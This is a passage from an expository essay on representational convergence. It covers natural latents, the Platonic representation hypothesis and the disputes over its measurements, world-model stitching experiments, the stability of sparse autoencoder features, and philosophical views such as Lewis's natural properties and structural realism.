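To see why this is enough, fix a value of *B*. The two observables are then independent, so anything Alice calculates from *X*₁ is independent of anything she calculates from *X*₂. But she can calculate *A* from either one, and the two answers always match. Independent quantities can match every time only if they are constant, so *A* has just one value for each value of *B*, which makes *A* a function of *B*.

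For the other direction, Bob may use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows *X*₁ can't learn more about it from *X*₂. Alice's guarantee covers this choice only if *A* is a function of *X*₁. Bob may also use *X*₂, so *A* must be a function of *X*₂ too.

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either state is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and given the temperature, the two states are nearly independent. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and any variable that fully explains the connection between the chunks must determine the temperature. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the theorem identifies the latent only up to an invertible recoding.

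The theorem's conditions need not hold exactly. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. If she starts out thinking every bias is equally likely, seeing the second batch leaves her with an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

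Often there is no natural latent. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that match 90% of the time. The only quantity that can be worked out with certainty from either bit alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the bits tend to match. Alice could use *X*₁ as her latent and Bob could use *X*₂. They would predict the pair equally well, but knowing one latent would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. Hempel's white phosphorus has a similar problem if *X*₁ is only the smell, because garlic has the same smell.

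Alice and Bob must also divide their observations in the same way. If Bob recorded the sums and differences of measurements from the two chunks of gas, he would have the same information, but the theorem wouldn't apply to his latents. So the theorem can show that they share some categories only if they already share others.

The theorem is about translation between two agents who already make the same predictions, so it can't show that natural latents improve accuracy. Wentworth and Lorell do expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents, for two reasons they offer as intuitions rather than proofs. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables, which should suit a system that can pass on only a little information. It also contains everything that both observables reveal, which should suit a system that can't rely on a single input. They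 suggest that people and AI systems communicate using words that stand for natural latents, although both sides would still have to work out which word stands for which latent.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either recover the reality that produced both.

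Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten other pictures the vision model represented as most similar to the picture, and the ten other captions the language model represented as most similar to the caption. The score is the share of the two lists that matches, where a picture matches its own caption. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other.

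"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that several pressures lead networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

They also prove convergence in an idealized world. Some networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If such a network represents *a* and *b* by vectors *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*), the best solution satisfies

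$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of the two occurring together. If waves and sand each appear 10% of the time and appear together 5% of the time, the fraction is 0.05/0.01 = 5. Now suppose every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one word. The words then occur together exactly as often as the pictures do, so a network trained on words and one trained on pictures arrive at the same similarities.

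This proof assumes that pictures and words are invertible recodings of each other, but real pictures and captions are not. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no description conveys what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. The proof also assumes that both networks have the same training goal, and that goal determines the similarities. Accuracy alone would not determine them, because by Huang's argument a forecaster can rearrange its representation in any invertible way without losing accuracy.

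### Disputes over the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when there is no real similarity. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. If each item's vector contains many more numbers than there are items, random vectors are all about equally dissimilar. Any two such tables look alike, so unrelated models can get a high score. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

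To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, repeated the whole procedure, and counted only the similarity beyond what shuffled data produced. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them.

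According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), comparing shared neighbours with CKA changes two things at once. The shared-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Agreement about which links belong to this network also rose with capability, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links had to match as well.

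Their stricter tests, however, penalize even small differences in distance. They multiply each shared link by a weight that depends on how closely its length matches in the two models. In the middle setting, a mismatch of 1% reduces the weight to 0.37 and one of 10% reduces it almost to zero, so models could agree fairly well about distances and still fail.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the measure of shared neighbours but used more pictures and captions. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pairs, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a photograph of a car with the only other car, whereas in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models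 and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between pictures and text stayed about the same as the collection grew.

Convergence may also have stopped rising with capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with better scores in science, mathematics and logic no longer matched vision models more closely. The earlier trend partly continued on two measures of ordinary language prediction. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to a length somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

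Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict mainly because they apply tests of different strength. Two models can agree about every item's neighbours and disagree about distances, so a pair can pass one test and fail another. Their own measurements weaken several of the conclusions:

- About 88% of the links that models share in You and colleagues' global measure connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so that measure is largely local too.
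- Ten neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from testing finer distinctions.
- The correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its direction.

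It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging on the same overall arrangement. The change of scale also can't explain why models of the same kind of data still agreed in the large collections. The evidence best supports the view that vision and language models share broad groupings but differ in the details.

### Comparing and joining world models

Those experiments compare models of pictures and text. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested systems that predict what follows an action. They trained the dynamics module of DINO-WM on top of four fixed image encoders. Three were transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on pictures with text) and MAE (trained to fill in missing parts of pictures). The fourth, ResNet, used an older convolutional design.

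In most tasks, the modules that used SigLIP and MAE became more similar internally to a module that used DINOv2. This similarity didn't come only from their encoders, because the overlap between neighbours usually fell when the modules first processed the pictures, then often rose as they learned to predict. The module that used ResNet stayed different throughout.

It was also the worst at planning on several tasks, so it may not have learned enough yet to converge. But in a maze task it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% for three larger versions of DINOv2, whose modules were among the most similar to the reference. At least on that task, a system could plan as well as the others without resembling them.

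Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one module to the last three of another. Between them they trained a small network to translate, and left everything else unchanged. This tests directly whether separately trained networks can be translated into each other, a question that Davidson's argument about languages leaves open. The table shows how often the joined models reached their goals in the maze and in a second navigation task, Wall:

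| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze (%) | Wall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90 | 62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76 | 64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84 | 42 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74 | 2 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88 | 50 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72 | 0 |

Translation between DINOv2 and SigLIP worked reasonably well both ways. On Wall, translation into MAE partly worked and translation out of it failed. Almudévar and Ortega explain that the direction can matter because a successful translation shows that the first model contains what the second one needs, but doesn't show that the second contains what the first needs. Li and colleagues think MAE's layers lacked the information needed for Wall. But the MAE model by itself succeeded on Wall more than half the time, so its layers must have contained something useful that the small connecting network couldn't translate.

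Almudévar and Ortega also prove that two systems can have exactly the same information about an answer without having the same information about the input, because each may keep different irrelevant details. If two systems have the same information about the answer to a detailed question, they also have the same information about the answer to any coarser question that follows from it. This gives some support to the idea that harder and more varied tasks leave less room for systems to differ. However, systems that keep the same information can still arrange it differently.

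### Features extracted from a network

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to describe a network's internal states in human terms. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as a mention of cats. If networks had one correct set of categories, we would hope to find the same features every time we used this method.

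In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and the same text, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. Paired autoencoders shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features on the small language model Pythia-160M, but only 30% of their 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

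Some of the features with no close counterpart in the second autoencoder were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. The small autoencoders were incomplete, since they missed some features that larger ones found. But the larger autoencoders' features were often combinations of features from a smaller one, so those features were not basic units.

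Even with a fixed list of features, there may be more than one way to describe a state. Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The state (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the sum of the third and fourth. Both descriptions use two features, and they have none in common. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this ambiguity can remain no matter how consistently an autoencoder learns its list. In two standard autoencoders for Pythia, matched features had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. But for a given piece of text, only 40% of the features active in either autoencoder were active in both.

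Nelson and colleagues also prove that the description becomes nearly unique if the features are distinct enough, occur in varied combinations and reproduce the network's activity accurately. On artificial data built from a known list of features, their redesigned autoencoder raised the overlap to 99.7%. On Pythia, it reproduced the activity more accurately than the standard design, but the overlap was only 38%. The researchers consider consistency a "bare minimum" for some uses of these features, including overseeing or steering a model. If two training runs give different lists of features, someone who reads only one list may miss a concept that appears only in the other.

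*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns of a comparable mistake about convergence, that of treating a chance correlation as a real representation. But there is also evidence that part of the list is stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a network builds every state from at most *K* of its "atomic" features, and that these occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other suitable list can describe the states exactly with fewer than *K* features each, and that any shorter list needs at least 2*K* for some of them. (Suitable lists exclude cases like the four directions above.)

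Their informal example is a person who only ever sees trees beside sidewalks and invents one word, "sidewalktree", for the pair. To describe a tree by itself, they would have to combine "sidewalktree" with another new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once either can appear without the other.

On this theory, a small autoencoder should find the most common features, and larger ones should keep them while adding rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in their 4,000-feature autoencoders had matches in every larger autoencoder they trained, up to 131,000 features. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the features matched, whereas principal component analysis usually produced no matches.

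These autoencoders all described the same two models, so neither the result nor the differences between autoencoders can show whether separately trained networks have the same features. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, a single network with a single set of predictions had several workable descriptions, as we would expect on the expression view.

### Natural properties, relations and overlapping worlds

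In 1983, David Lewis held that things that share a natural property really resemble each other, while things that are all grue need not. He thought the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties were more natural the more briefly they could be defined in those terms. Theodore Sider extended the idea in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) to every kind of word, including "there is". In his view, the world has a structure, and the best descriptions are "joint-carving", meaning that they divide the world where it is really divided.

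Sider imagines a universe full of fluid, red in one half and blue in the other. Its inhabitants ignore this boundary and draw a diagonal one, calling everything on one side "bred" and everything on the other "rue". Sider thinks they have missed something about their world, even though everything they say may be true. They won't necessarily predict less accurately. Someone who knows only that a spot is bred can't be sure of its colour, but someone who also knows its exact position can be. The diagonal categories reduce accuracy only if using them also discards information.

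If natural properties make the world easier to learn, accurate systems should tend to find them, and convergence would be some evidence for Lewis and Sider's view. But vision and language models seem to share broad groupings such as cars and dogs, not mass and charge. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly hadn't learned Newton's law of force. A follower of Lewis could reply that dogs are a fairly natural category too, though that reply makes the theory harder to test.

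The findings about neighbours and distances fit more easily with structural realism, which John Worrall revived in 1989 to explain what survives when scientists replace a theory. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in a material called the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects. Worrall concluded that science can be right about the relations between things while being wrong about what those things are. James Ladyman and others went further and suggested that relations may be all there is.

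Networks that represent the same pictures as similar, but differ in the exact distances between them, also share mainly relations. The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for structural realist views in 1928. One can define relations with any structure on any collection with enough members, so we learn very little about the world from knowing only that some relations in it have a certain structure. The objection has less force here, because the researchers fixed both the items and the relation of closeness in advance. However, closeness in a network is a relation between representations, and a structural realist still has to show that it corresponds to a relation in the world.

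Koepke and colleagues prefer a pluralist reading. They borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as a bat's world of echoes. They think the worlds of vision and language models, like those of different species, may overlap only partly. They compared the models on ImageNet photographs using CKA, which mainly reflects broad differences, and found that vision models agreed with language models about 83% to 92% as well as with each other. On a measure that ranks all the distances between items, the figure was only 51% to 58%. Each kind of model represented the details consistently, so the details were not just noise.

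### Shared world or shared training?

Convergence is evidence that the world has natural categories only to the extent that it would be less likely without them. Suppose networks have a 95% chance of converging if the world has natural categories, and a 90% chance if it doesn't but the networks have similar training. Observing convergence then multiplies the odds in favour of natural categories by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

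Many similarities in training could explain the agreement. People wrote the Wikipedia captions about the pictures, so human categories had already shaped both sides of the comparison. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and prefer designs that suit the available hardware, which could also make models alike. Their proposal is close to convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is approaching the truth. But astronomers who used Ptolemy's system also agreed for centuries, largely because they had learned from the same books.

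Shared architecture could also explain some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. It concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. I would not put much weight on the 0.864 figure, because CKA can be high for models that have little in common. Untrained models also receive the same text, so their representations can reflect some of the similarities in that text without any learning. The persistent difference between ResNet and the transformers is better evidence that architecture matters.

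*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity alone are unlikely to explain the alignment, because a representation also depends on the data. A realist can accept this, since data from different sources may be similar because they come from the same world. In that case, "similar data" and "a shared reality" are partly the same explanation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* says the hypothesis can be read modestly, as the claim that models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this.

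Both sides of the dispute about categories can accept the modest claim. Two systems may learn the same statistics because both predict well, yet store them using different categories. To show that accuracy itself favours certain categories, researchers would have to vary the data, architecture and training goal widely, and find that the systems' categories became more alike as their predictions improved. The comparison of world models varied only the image encoder, and the systems most similar to each other did not always plan best.
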